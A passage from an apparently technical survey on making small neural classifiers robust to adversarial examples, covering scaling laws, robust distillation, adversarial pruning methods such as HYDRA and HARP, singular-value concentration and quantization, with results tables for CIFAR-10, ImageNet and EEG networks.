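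The table compares small and large networks on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the accuracies of the first three networks, and *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) gives their sizes. The last two are from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). MobileNetV2 is a network designed for phones. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

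| Network | Parameters | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | TRADES | 80.6 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | TRADES | 81.9 | 49.2 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | TRADES | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | TRADES with generated images | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | About 365 million | TRADES with generated images | 93.7 | 73.7 |

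WideResNet-34-10 has 20 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and needs about 70 times as many operations per image. Its robust accuracy is 5.9 points higher, or about 1.4 points for each doubling of the parameter count. WideResNet-82-8 has only 1.7 times as many parameters as WideResNet-34-10, but its robust accuracy is 18.5 points higher. At 1.4 points per doubling, size would account for about one of those points. So roughly 7 points of the 24-point gap between MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-82-8 come from size, and 17 come from better training.

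This division is rough. Besides adding images, Bartoldson and colleagues trained for longer and averaged the weights over the course of training, and larger networks may benefit more from extra data. But the division suggests that a phone's memory limit doesn't explain the whole gap.

Even the ranking by size depends on how the networks are trained. When Zi and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' original method instead of TRADES, MobileNetV2 had slightly higher robust accuracy than ResNet-18 (46.3% compared with 45.8%), despite having a fifth of the parameters. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, MobileNetV2 led by 24.7% to 21.8%. These figures are for the best version of each network saved during training. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had lost 2.2 points and MobileNetV2 0.4, so the larger network may have overfitted more.

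In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert separated the effect of data from that of training time. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes certificates against $\ell_2$ attacks easy to compute. They used subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and made more passes through the smaller ones to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy for a perturbation budget of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

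Prach and Lampert's networks were also large enough to fit the training images robustly. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images for a budget of 1, about seven times the usual one, but did much worse on test images. They conclude that capacity isn't the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

Prach and Lampert also found a reason why robust classification needs more data. Images vary much more in some directions than in others. When they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the total variance remained, yet an ordinary network could still classify 85% of test images correctly. An attacker can erase the faint patterns that remain with small changes, so a robust network has to learn from stronger patterns, which are harder to generalize from.

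### Training a smaller network on more images

Generated images are one source of extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues used diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to produce up to 300 million new images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on data sets of different sizes and quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

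$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The loss combines errors on clean and altered images. $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. Poorer generated images increase $E$ and change the value of $B$, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their quality.

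Bartoldson and colleagues used this kind of formula to find the network size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. The previous best network, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters, was trained on more images with the same computation and scored about a point higher.

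A designer can go further and train for longer to get a smaller network. According to the formula, a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation, which means training on 2.2 times as many images, since computation is proportional to $ND$. By the same calculation, a network a quarter of the best size needs roughly 50% more computation, and one a tenth of the best size needs several times as much. Below some size, no number of images is enough, because the term $A/N^a$ alone is larger than the sum of the two terms for the network of the best size.

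This is encouraging for a server with limited memory, but less so for a phone. Even WideResNet-82-8 takes up 316 MB at four bytes per weight, while MobileNetV2 takes up 9 MB. MobileNetV2 is also smaller than any network Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit the formula, so the formula can't reliably predict how millions of generated images would affect its robustness.

They also predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%, no matter how large the network and data set are. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered.

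To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that the best network had misclassified. From their answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some appeared to show another class. More than a quarter of the network's apparent errors were on images whose labels may no longer have been right. Without those images, its robust accuracy was 79.5% instead of 73.7%. The study was small and the judges weren't independent, but it suggests that a small network's distance from 100% overstates how much it could improve.

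### Width and depth

Widening a network increases its parameter count faster than deepening it does. WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million parameters. Making it almost three times as deep raises the count to 20 million, while making it three times as wide raises it to 53 million. A deep, narrow network can still be slow because its layers run in sequence.

These experiments show less clearly whether width or depth does more for robustness. Mądry and colleagues changed only the width. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted includes only the total number of parameters, and it predicted the loss well for networks of different shapes. That suggests shape had no large separate effect within the range they tested, but they didn't set out to compare equally large networks of different shapes. In theory, width and depth can have different effects, since Kim and colleagues' worst-case data sets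 require a wide first layer however deep the network is.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation can improve a small network without adding computation at deployment. In ordinary distillation, the small network, called the student, learns to reproduce another network's class probabilities on unaltered images. For a photograph of a cat, this other network, the teacher, might assign 70% to cat and 20% to dog, which is more informative than the label alone.

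Goldblum and colleagues found that this sometimes passes on robustness too. A ResNet-18 with 44.5% robust accuracy under PGD produced a MobileNetV2 with 38.2%, even though the student had never seen an altered image. Other teachers passed on much less, so Goldblum and colleagues added an attack to the training loop. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), solves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_w^t(x'),T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_w^t(x),y\big)\Big],$$

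where $S$ is the student, $T$ is the teacher and $x'$ is the altered image that maximizes the student's loss on the true label $y$, within the budget.

The first term pushes the student's output on the altered image toward the teacher's output on the original. The temperature $t$ divides the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. It also shrinks the gradients, and the factor $t^2$ compensates for this. The second term trains the student to label the original image correctly, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

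For most tests on CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term, so the true label affects training only through the attack. With a WideResNet-34-10 as its teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 50.4% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 80.5% and 46.9% for adversarial training without a teacher. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but reduced robust accuracy to 46.3%.

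The 3.5-point gain in robust accuracy is partly due to a weak baseline. Zi and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 without a teacher to 50.1% robust accuracy under a similar attack, and ARD improved on that by only 0.8 points. Under AutoAttack, ARD's improvement was 2.0 points.

Zi and colleagues changed ARD by removing the true labels altogether. Their method is called Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), and its loss is

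$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big).$$

The student copies the teacher's probabilities on the original image as well as on the altered one. The attack also has a different aim, which is to find the altered image on which the student's answer differs most from the teacher's answer on the original. Zi and colleagues set the temperature to 1 because they found they no longer needed it.

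The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher for both distillation methods.

| Training | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, robust | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without a teacher | 82.5 | 46.3 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| ARD | 83.2 | 48.3 | 83.9 | 49.2 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 | 50.2 | 83.4 | 51.5 |

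MobileNetV2 reached a robust accuracy of 47.2% when trained with TRADES and no teacher. RSLAD closed about half of the gap between that and the teacher's 53.1%, though MobileNetV2 has 5% of the teacher's parameters. Longer training accounted for a small part of RSLAD's advantage over ARD. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, to match RSLAD, ResNet-18 gained 0.5 of the 2.3 points that separated the methods.

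Soft labels helped only when they came from a robust teacher. When Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with the probabilities of an ordinarily trained teacher instead of a robust one, ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.9%. Labels made by moving a fixed amount of probability from the true class to the others gave 47.9%.

The later *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) trains the student to match both the teacher's answers and the way they change when the input changes slightly. On CIFAR-100, this raised MobileNetV2's accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.6% to 27.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. RSLAD had reached 26.1% on the same task, from a baseline of 24.7%. The baselines differ by more than the final results do, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

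Distillation also takes a lot of training time. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to train a MobileNetV2 with ARD, about as long as adversarial training without a teacher. A faster version, which updates the attack and the weights together, took 5 hours, but its students had only 37% robust accuracy under PGD. Designers who support many kinds of phone may have to repeat the training for each size of network. *ProARD* (2025) describes a method meant to avoid this repetition by providing robust students in a wide range of sizes.

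### When the teacher is too strong

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with each of six teachers, ranging from another ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16. The students' robust accuracy rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They suggest that the largest teachers' outputs were too complex for the student to learn. However, the two largest teachers came from another research group, while the other four were trained with TRADES, so differences in training may explain part of the fall.

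The problem is worse in ordinary distillation, which trains the student without adversarial examples. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 into MobileNetV2, the student's robust accuracy was only 5.5%, compared with the teacher's 45.8%. Its clean accuracy was 92.5%, higher than the teacher's 84.4% and close to the 93.5% that MobileNetV2 reached with a non-robust teacher.

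A likely explanation is that the teacher had almost memorized the training images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which has nearly the same architecture, had a loss of 0.02 on altered training images, or a probability of about 98% for the right class. Outputs that close to certainty give the student little more information than the true label. Training then doesn't penalize the student for relying on the same faint patterns as an ordinary network.

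If this is right, stopping the teacher's training earlier should make the student more robust. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that the student is most robust when the teacher's training stops at a certain point before the end.

The choice of teacher matters much less when the student also trains against attacks during distillation. With ARD, a ResNet-18 teacher with 44.5% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 student with 50.2%, and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 56.6% produced a student with 50.4%. Even a ResNet-18 teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6%. Most of the student's robustness in these tests therefore came from its own training against attacks. A designer who lacks a very large robust model can still get most of the benefit from a moderately sized one.

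### Fewer classes

Spam and malware filters usually have only two classes, which may make them easier to defend. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found that networks with fewer output classes were less susceptible to attack. They also improved robustness by replacing a classifier with a combination of two-class networks, a method that worked alongside adversarial training.

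Part of the reason may be that an attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for when there are only two classes. In a ten-class problem, the right class has to score higher than nine others, some of which may look very similar to it. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees had a certified robust error of 3.8% on 2s and 6s, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network with 3 million weights had an error of 10.7% on all ten digits under an attack with the same budget. However, 2s and 6s are easier to tell apart than some other pairs of digits.

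Splitting a many-class classifier increases the computation for each decision. Ten classes need ten networks if each network separates one class from the rest. A two-class filter needs only one, so evidence that small networks perform poorly on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the difficulty for filters of the same size.

Qian and colleagues also found that more detailed labels can improve clean accuracy but harm robustness. A designer might therefore hesitate to train a malware filter to name the malware family as well as flag the file. Zi and colleagues' comparison showed that a teacher's probabilities, which are also more detailed than a label, help or harm depending on whether the teacher is robust. This would reconcile the success of RSLAD with Qian and colleagues' finding.

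### From photographs to filters

A filter's task can be hard even with only two classes, because "malicious" covers many unrelated families of programs. The MobileNetV2 trained with RSLAD also misclassifies 17% of unaltered photographs. That error rate is far too high for a mail filter, where a small gain in robust accuracy may not justify any increase in false alarms.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions how much such benchmark scores reveal about robustness even for images. Attacks on malware filters also differ from those in the image tests. A budget of 8/255 has no meaning for the binary features that many of these filters use, and training against small changes to every pixel may offer little protection against sparse attacks. The designer can keep the training procedure but has to replace PGD with an attack that makes permitted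 changes to malicious files. Because legitimate files stay unaltered, the network has less to learn than in the CIFAR-10 tests, where the attacker alters every image.

Extra data may carry over better to malware detection, because security companies constantly receive new files. Generating realistic malware would be harder than generating small photographs, but a company may not need to. RSLAD doesn't use true labels, so a large robust model on a server could assign probabilities to files that no analyst has examined, and a small network on the phone could learn from those probabilities. The company would first need a large model that is robust to the changes malware authors actually make, and would have to keep updating it as malware changes.

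## Tests of pruned, factored and quantized networks

A designer who already has a large robust network can compress it directly instead of distilling it into a smaller one. Pruning removes weights, factoring replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, and quantization stores or computes numbers with fewer bits. Researchers disagree about whether compression makes a network easier to evade, partly because they compressed different kinds of networks and used attacks of different strengths.

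### Pruning an ordinary network

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported that moderately sparse networks resist attacks better than dense ones. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. Robustness to both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks rose as they pruned, but fell once the networks became too sparse, sometimes before clean accuracy did.

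Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly an attacker can reduce the margin, the right class's lead over its closest rival. They prove that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant near an input. But removing weights can also shrink the margin, which can offset the benefit. Halving every weight in the last layer, for example, halves both the Lipschitz constant and the margin but leaves every decision unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that sparse networks are harder to evade.

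The experimental results also depend on the attack. The table compares two heavily pruned digit networks, which Guo and colleagues found online, with the dense originals. FGSM has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, and DeepFool searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that makes the network mislabel an image.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average change DeepFool needs |
|---|---|---|---|
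| Fully connected, dense | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| Convolutional, dense | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| Convolutional, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

By these figures, pruning made the fully connected network more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and less robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. The evidence on $\ell_\infty$ attacks is weak, though, because Guo and colleagues used only FGSM and a variant that begins with a random step. Mądry and colleagues had shown that a network can withstand FGSM and still have no robustness to PGD.

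An ordinary network usually has almost no robust accuracy under a strong attack. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with one, a VGG-16 (a 16-layer convolutional network) whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%. They deleted half of its weights, choosing the deletions to minimize the loss on attacked images, and left the other weights unchanged. This raised robust accuracy to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG-16. Choosing which weights to delete is a kind of training, so a pruned network may be robust because the choice took attacks into account rather than because the network is sparse.

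Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, review studies that reached opposite conclusions about pruning. They suggest that the outcome depends on what researchers remove, when they remove it, how they choose it and whether they use adversarial training.

### Choosing weights by their effect under attack

Sehwag and colleagues designed their method, also called HYDRA, mainly to prune networks that are already robust. It tries to solve

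$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0\le k}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_{w\odot m}(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each of the $N$ weights that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and $\|m\|_0$ counts the 1s. The product $w\odot m$ sets the deleted weights to zero. There are far too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA searches by gradient descent:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
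2. Give each weight a score, which starts out proportional to the weight itself.
3. Run the network using only the $k$ weights with the largest scores, attack it, and adjust all the scores to reduce the loss. Weights that are currently left out also get new scores, so they can return.
4. After 20 passes through the data, delete the weights with the smallest scores for good and train the others adversarially for another 100 passes.

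The table gives clean and robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. The full network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Weights removed | Compact network trained from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
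| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

At 90% pruning, HYDRA's robust accuracy is only 1.8 points higher than that of magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. At 99%, the difference grows to 7.6 points, and training a compact network from scratch does much worse than either method. Fairly robust networks with that few weights exist, but ordinary adversarial training finds one only if it starts with a larger network.

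HYDRA also depends on magnitude pruning more than its objective suggests. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the weights random starting scores, robust accuracy with 90% of the weights pruned was about 45%, lower than with magnitude pruning. The search works well when it starts with scores based on the weights' sizes and then corrects which weights to prune.

Certified accuracy does not depend on an attack, so it avoids the risk that a weak attack will make a pruned network look too robust. Sehwag and colleagues also pruned networks trained to be certifiable with interval bounds, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The larger of two CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 45.5% before pruning, 47.0% after HYDRA removed 90% of the weights, and 39.4% after it removed 99%. For the smaller network, the figures were 42.0%, 42.9% and 29.5%. Removing 90% of the weights therefore did not lower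 certified accuracy in either network, but removing 99% did, especially in the smaller one, which had less spare capacity.

### How much to remove from each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which creates a bottleneck at extreme pruning rates. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights. Removing 99.9% of them leaves about two, and all the information the network receives about the image has to pass through them.

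Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, therefore train the pruning rate of each layer together with the scores. Their method, HARP, adds a penalty to the adversarial loss:

$$\gamma\,\max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{a\cdot\text{all weights}}-1,\ 0\right\}.$$

Here $a$ is the target share of weights to keep. The penalty is zero once the network as a whole meets this target, so HARP can prune one layer less by pruning another more. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the target share, which prevents training from deleting a layer completely. The factor $\gamma$ starts small and grows in steps, so training puts most emphasis on robustness at first and more on size later.

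The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All the full networks were products of PGD training.

| Network | Full | HYDRA, 99% removed | HARP, 99% removed | HYDRA, 99.9% removed | HARP, 99.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 75.5 / 40.9 | 80.1 / 45.6 | 34.6 / 24.0 | 63.8 / 34.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.7 / 42.1 | 67.3 / 36.2 | 78.2 / 42.5 | 23.4 / 19.7 | 59.4 / 32.2 |

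HARP removed 99% of the weights without reducing robust accuracy, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Robust accuracy did fall when the original network was better. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES fell from 49.5% to 45.5%, about where the PGD-trained one ended.

After 99% pruning, a ResNet-18 has about 112,000 weights left, about a twentieth as many as Zi and colleagues' MobileNetV2. Yet it comes close to the clean and robust accuracy that MobileNetV2 reached with adversarial training and no teacher. The device must also store the positions of the remaining weights, which takes at least about eight bits per weight when 1% remain. With 8-bit weights, the file would be around 225 kB, compared with 2.3 MB for MobileNetV2. But hardware that still multiplies by the zeros would run the pruned ResNet-18 no faster than the full one.

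Networks trained for harder tasks can lose fewer weights before their accuracy falls. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Zhao and Wressnegger started with a ResNet-50 that had 60.3% clean and 28.8% robust accuracy. Removing 90% of the weights with HARP reduced these to 55.2% and 22.6%, and removing 99% reduced them to 34.6% and 11.2%.

The measured loss of robustness from pruning also depends on the attack used in the test. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, HARP was used to prune a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 by 99%. Robust accuracy stayed at about 57% under a 10-step PGD attack but fell from 42.1% to 36.4% under AutoAttack. HYDRA did better under AutoAttack, with 40.7%.

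### What the robust methods add

HARP learns a pruning rate for each layer and scores that determine which weights to remove. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two separately on a ResNet-18. With 99% of the weights removed, learning only the rates and choosing weights within each layer by size gave 46.6% robust accuracy under PGD. Learning only the scores, with equal rates across layers, gave 43.7%, and learning both gave 50.4%. With 99.9% removed, learning only the scores did better than learning only the rates (35.9% versus 27.5%), and learning both gave 39.4%.

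Layer rates can also be set without using attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger ran HYDRA with layer rates from LAMP, a pruning rule based on weight size. At 99% sparsity, this raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 50.1%, almost as high as HARP's. On ImageNet, however, the LAMP rates made HYDRA worse.

These comparisons make it less surprising that adversarial pruning methods often gain little over a good simple one. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports that systematic benchmarks, including *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), have found only marginal benefits over pruning by weight magnitude. The large gains in HYDRA's and HARP's own tests come mostly at pruning rates of 99% or more, and against baselines that prune every layer equally. A designer who only needs to remove 90% of the weights could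 reasonably start with magnitude pruning, suitable pruning rates for each layer, and adversarial retraining.

### Removing filters and directions

Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters, saves time on ordinary hardware but lowers robust accuracy much more than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters by size, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7%, and choosing the filters with HYDRA only raised it to 38.0%. Halving the filters in every layer removes about three quarters of the weights, since each remaining filter also has half as many inputs. Robust accuracy was higher, at 41.7%, when HYDRA removed 99% of the weights individually.

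Losing capacity is one reason. Another, which Barsbey and colleagues propose, is that a network trained to be easy to compress in this way concentrates its strength in a few directions. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, which stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by its own factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$, is the most that the layer can amplify an $\ell_2$ change in its input. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the layer's overall strength.

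A layer with singular values $(1,1,1,1)$ and a layer with $(2,0,0,0)$ both have a Frobenius norm of 2. They also amplify random noise equally on average, because a random input of length 1 gives an output with a mean squared length of 1 in both. In the first layer, an input change of length 0.1 produces an output change of length 0.1 whatever its direction. In the second, an attacker can put the whole change in the one strong direction and produce an output change of length 0.2. If three layers like the second follow one another and their strong directions line up, the original change grows eightfold.

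The concentrated layer is also the one that is easy to compress, since three of its four directions contribute nothing. Barsbey and colleagues prove the general relation for a layer with $h$ singular values:

$$\|W\|_2\ \le\ \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

Here $k$ is the number of dominant singular values, $\tau$ is the share of the sum of all singular values that the others contribute, and $\beta$ is the spread of the dominant values. The spread is 0 if the dominant values are all equal and approaches 1 if the smallest is tiny compared with the largest. The proof first shows that $k(1-\beta)\|W\|_2$ is at most $1-\tau$ times the sum of all singular values, because the dominant values add up to that amount and each is at least $1-\beta$ times the largest, $\|W\|_2$. It then bounds the sum of all singular values by $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$.

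The bound is 1 for four equal values, which is exact, and 4 for the concentrated layer, which is twice the true value. The bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds, corrected for how closely the strong directions of neighbouring layers align. In tests on small digit classifiers, this bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two were closely correlated (0.947).

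Factoring a layer's weight matrix limits its number of nonzero singular values. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million weights. Replacing its matrix with the product of a 2,000-by-100 matrix and a 100-by-2,000 matrix reduces that to 400,000, but at most 100 of the 2,000 singular values can then be nonzero. If the Frobenius norm stays the same, the largest singular value must be at least $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times what it would be if all 2,000 were equal.

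The harm that Barsbey and colleagues describe comes from training, when a penalty or a factored design makes the network rely on a few strong directions. The compressed network inherits this weakness from the full network, since deleting the small singular values of a finished layer doesn't enlarge the largest one.

#### Sparse weights and sparse neurons

The $\ell_1$ norm of a neuron's weights determines its sensitivity to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as it did for a linear classifier. The neuron with the largest norm is the most sensitive in its layer, so concentrating a layer's strength in a few neurons makes the layer more sensitive.

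Concentrating a single neuron's strength in a few of its weights makes it less sensitive to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, unlike concentrating a network's strength in a few neurons. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change the score of a neuron with weights $(1,1,1,1)$ by up to $4\varepsilon$, but can change the score of one with weights $(2,0,0,0)$, which have the same $\ell_2$ norm, by only $2\varepsilon$. Barsbey and colleagues confirmed that an $\ell_1$ penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from relying on few neurons, but it didn't help when the network relied on few singular directions.

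The arrangement of the remaining weights explains some of the apparent conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, who removed individual weights. Scattered zeros can make a network less sensitive to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while a network with the same number of nonzero weights can be more sensitive if a few neurons or directions dominate.

### Tests of the concentration mechanism

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on handwritten digits, using a penalty that concentrates the singular values. They kept the layer's Frobenius norm fixed so that only its structure could change. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and its robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks increasingly followed the strongest singular directions, and the change they caused in the hidden layer grew relative to the signal from the original image.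 The relative size matters because amplifying both equally would not help the attacker.

Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and a WideResNet on SVHN. They also fine-tuned two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, with a penalty that favours a small number of dominant neurons. The table gives the accuracies in percent. Networks without full adversarial training had almost no robust accuracy at the usual attack budgets, so they tested those networks at a quarter of these budgets (2/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks).

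| Strength of the penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT on CIFAR-10, robust | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin on SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

With the strongest penalty, the Swin transformer lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy but 30 points of robust accuracy. A designer who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the penalty was almost harmless. At low penalty strengths the harm was slight, and the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet became a little more robust before their robustness fell at higher strengths.

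Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but networks that were easier to compress were still less robust. Adversarial examples made up half of each training batch, and the test attacks used the usual budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

The penalty still helps if a device can only hold a heavily pruned network. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one of which was also trained with the penalty. The network trained without the penalty was more robust before pruning, but it lost accuracy much faster as they removed filters. At high pruning rates, the penalized network was more accurate and more robust, though neither pruned network matched the full one. After retraining, robust accuracy still fell much faster than clean accuracy as the pruning rate rose, even when the retraining included attacks.

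Concentration also makes it easier to find a universal adversarial example, a single change that makes the network misclassify many inputs. When Barsbey and colleagues increased a network's overall strength without concentrating it, ordinary attacks became more effective but universal ones did not. An attacker may be able to compute one change against a concentrated network and reuse it, which is a particular worry when the same model runs on millions of phones.

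#### Two remedies

The bound suggests two ways to reduce the harm. One is to prune layers at different rates. Barsbey and colleagues capped the share of total filter strength that any layer could lose, removed as many filters from each layer as the cap allowed, and adjusted the cap until the whole network reached the required size. Layers with many weak filters therefore lose more filters than layers whose filters are all important. HARP also uses unequal rates, but this method requires no extra training.

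The other remedy is to reduce the spread $\beta$. During training, Barsbey and colleagues penalized differences in strength among the top 5% of each layer's filters, which made the dominant filters more equal without increasing their number. Both remedies improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning. Penalizing alignment between the strong directions of neighbouring layers also helped in their tests. They doubt that any such remedy can remove the danger completely, and recommend moderate pruning combined with quantization or distillation.

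Part of HARP's success may come from the same mechanism. Barsbey and colleagues found that it produced layers with smaller $\ell_\infty$ amplification than equal-rate pruning did, although its objective does not target this. The baseline they compared it with used ordinary training, so HARP's adversarial training could explain part of the difference. But they found the same effect in grouped kernel pruning, a structured method without adversarial training.

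### What rounding does to an attack

Quantization keeps every weight but makes each one less precise. Rounding can remove a small change or enlarge it. Suppose a device rounds pixels from the usual 256 grey levels to 16, spaced 17 apart. A pixel at 100 rounds to 102, and it still rounds to 102 if an attacker raises it by 8, to 108. A pixel at 105 also rounds to 102, but if the attacker raises it by 8, to 113, it rounds to 119, so the change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

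If the pixel values are spread evenly, 8 out of every 17 cross a boundary, so the average change after rounding is still 8. Rounding protects a classifier only if most values are far from the boundaries, as in Nakkiran's example or in black-and-white digits. Rounding to 8 bits does not change the pixels of an ordinary image, which already have 256 levels.

The hidden layers of a quantized network also round their values. Earlier layers may enlarge a change to the input so much that rounding no longer removes it, and each later layer can then round the affected values to different levels. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) counters this by keeping the network's Lipschitz constant small while training it for quantization, so that changes don't grow from layer to layer.

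Rounding also hides the gradient that PGD follows. Testers commonly use a straight-through gradient instead, running the network with rounding but computing the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. They can also design the attack on the full-precision network and apply it to the quantized one. If that attack succeeds more often than one designed directly on the quantized network, the direct attack was too weak and its result overstates the network's robustness.

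### Eight-bit and pruned networks for brain signals

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) made this check on networks that are already small. The networks classify EEG signals (electrical activity measured on the scalp) by which of four movements a person is imagining. The data came from nine people. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.005 on signals scaled to a standard range, and PGD used 20 steps and five restarts. The table gives the results for EEGNet, one of the two networks they tested.

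| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32 bits) | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 50% of weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8 bits, retrained with rounding | 57.5% | 22.5% |

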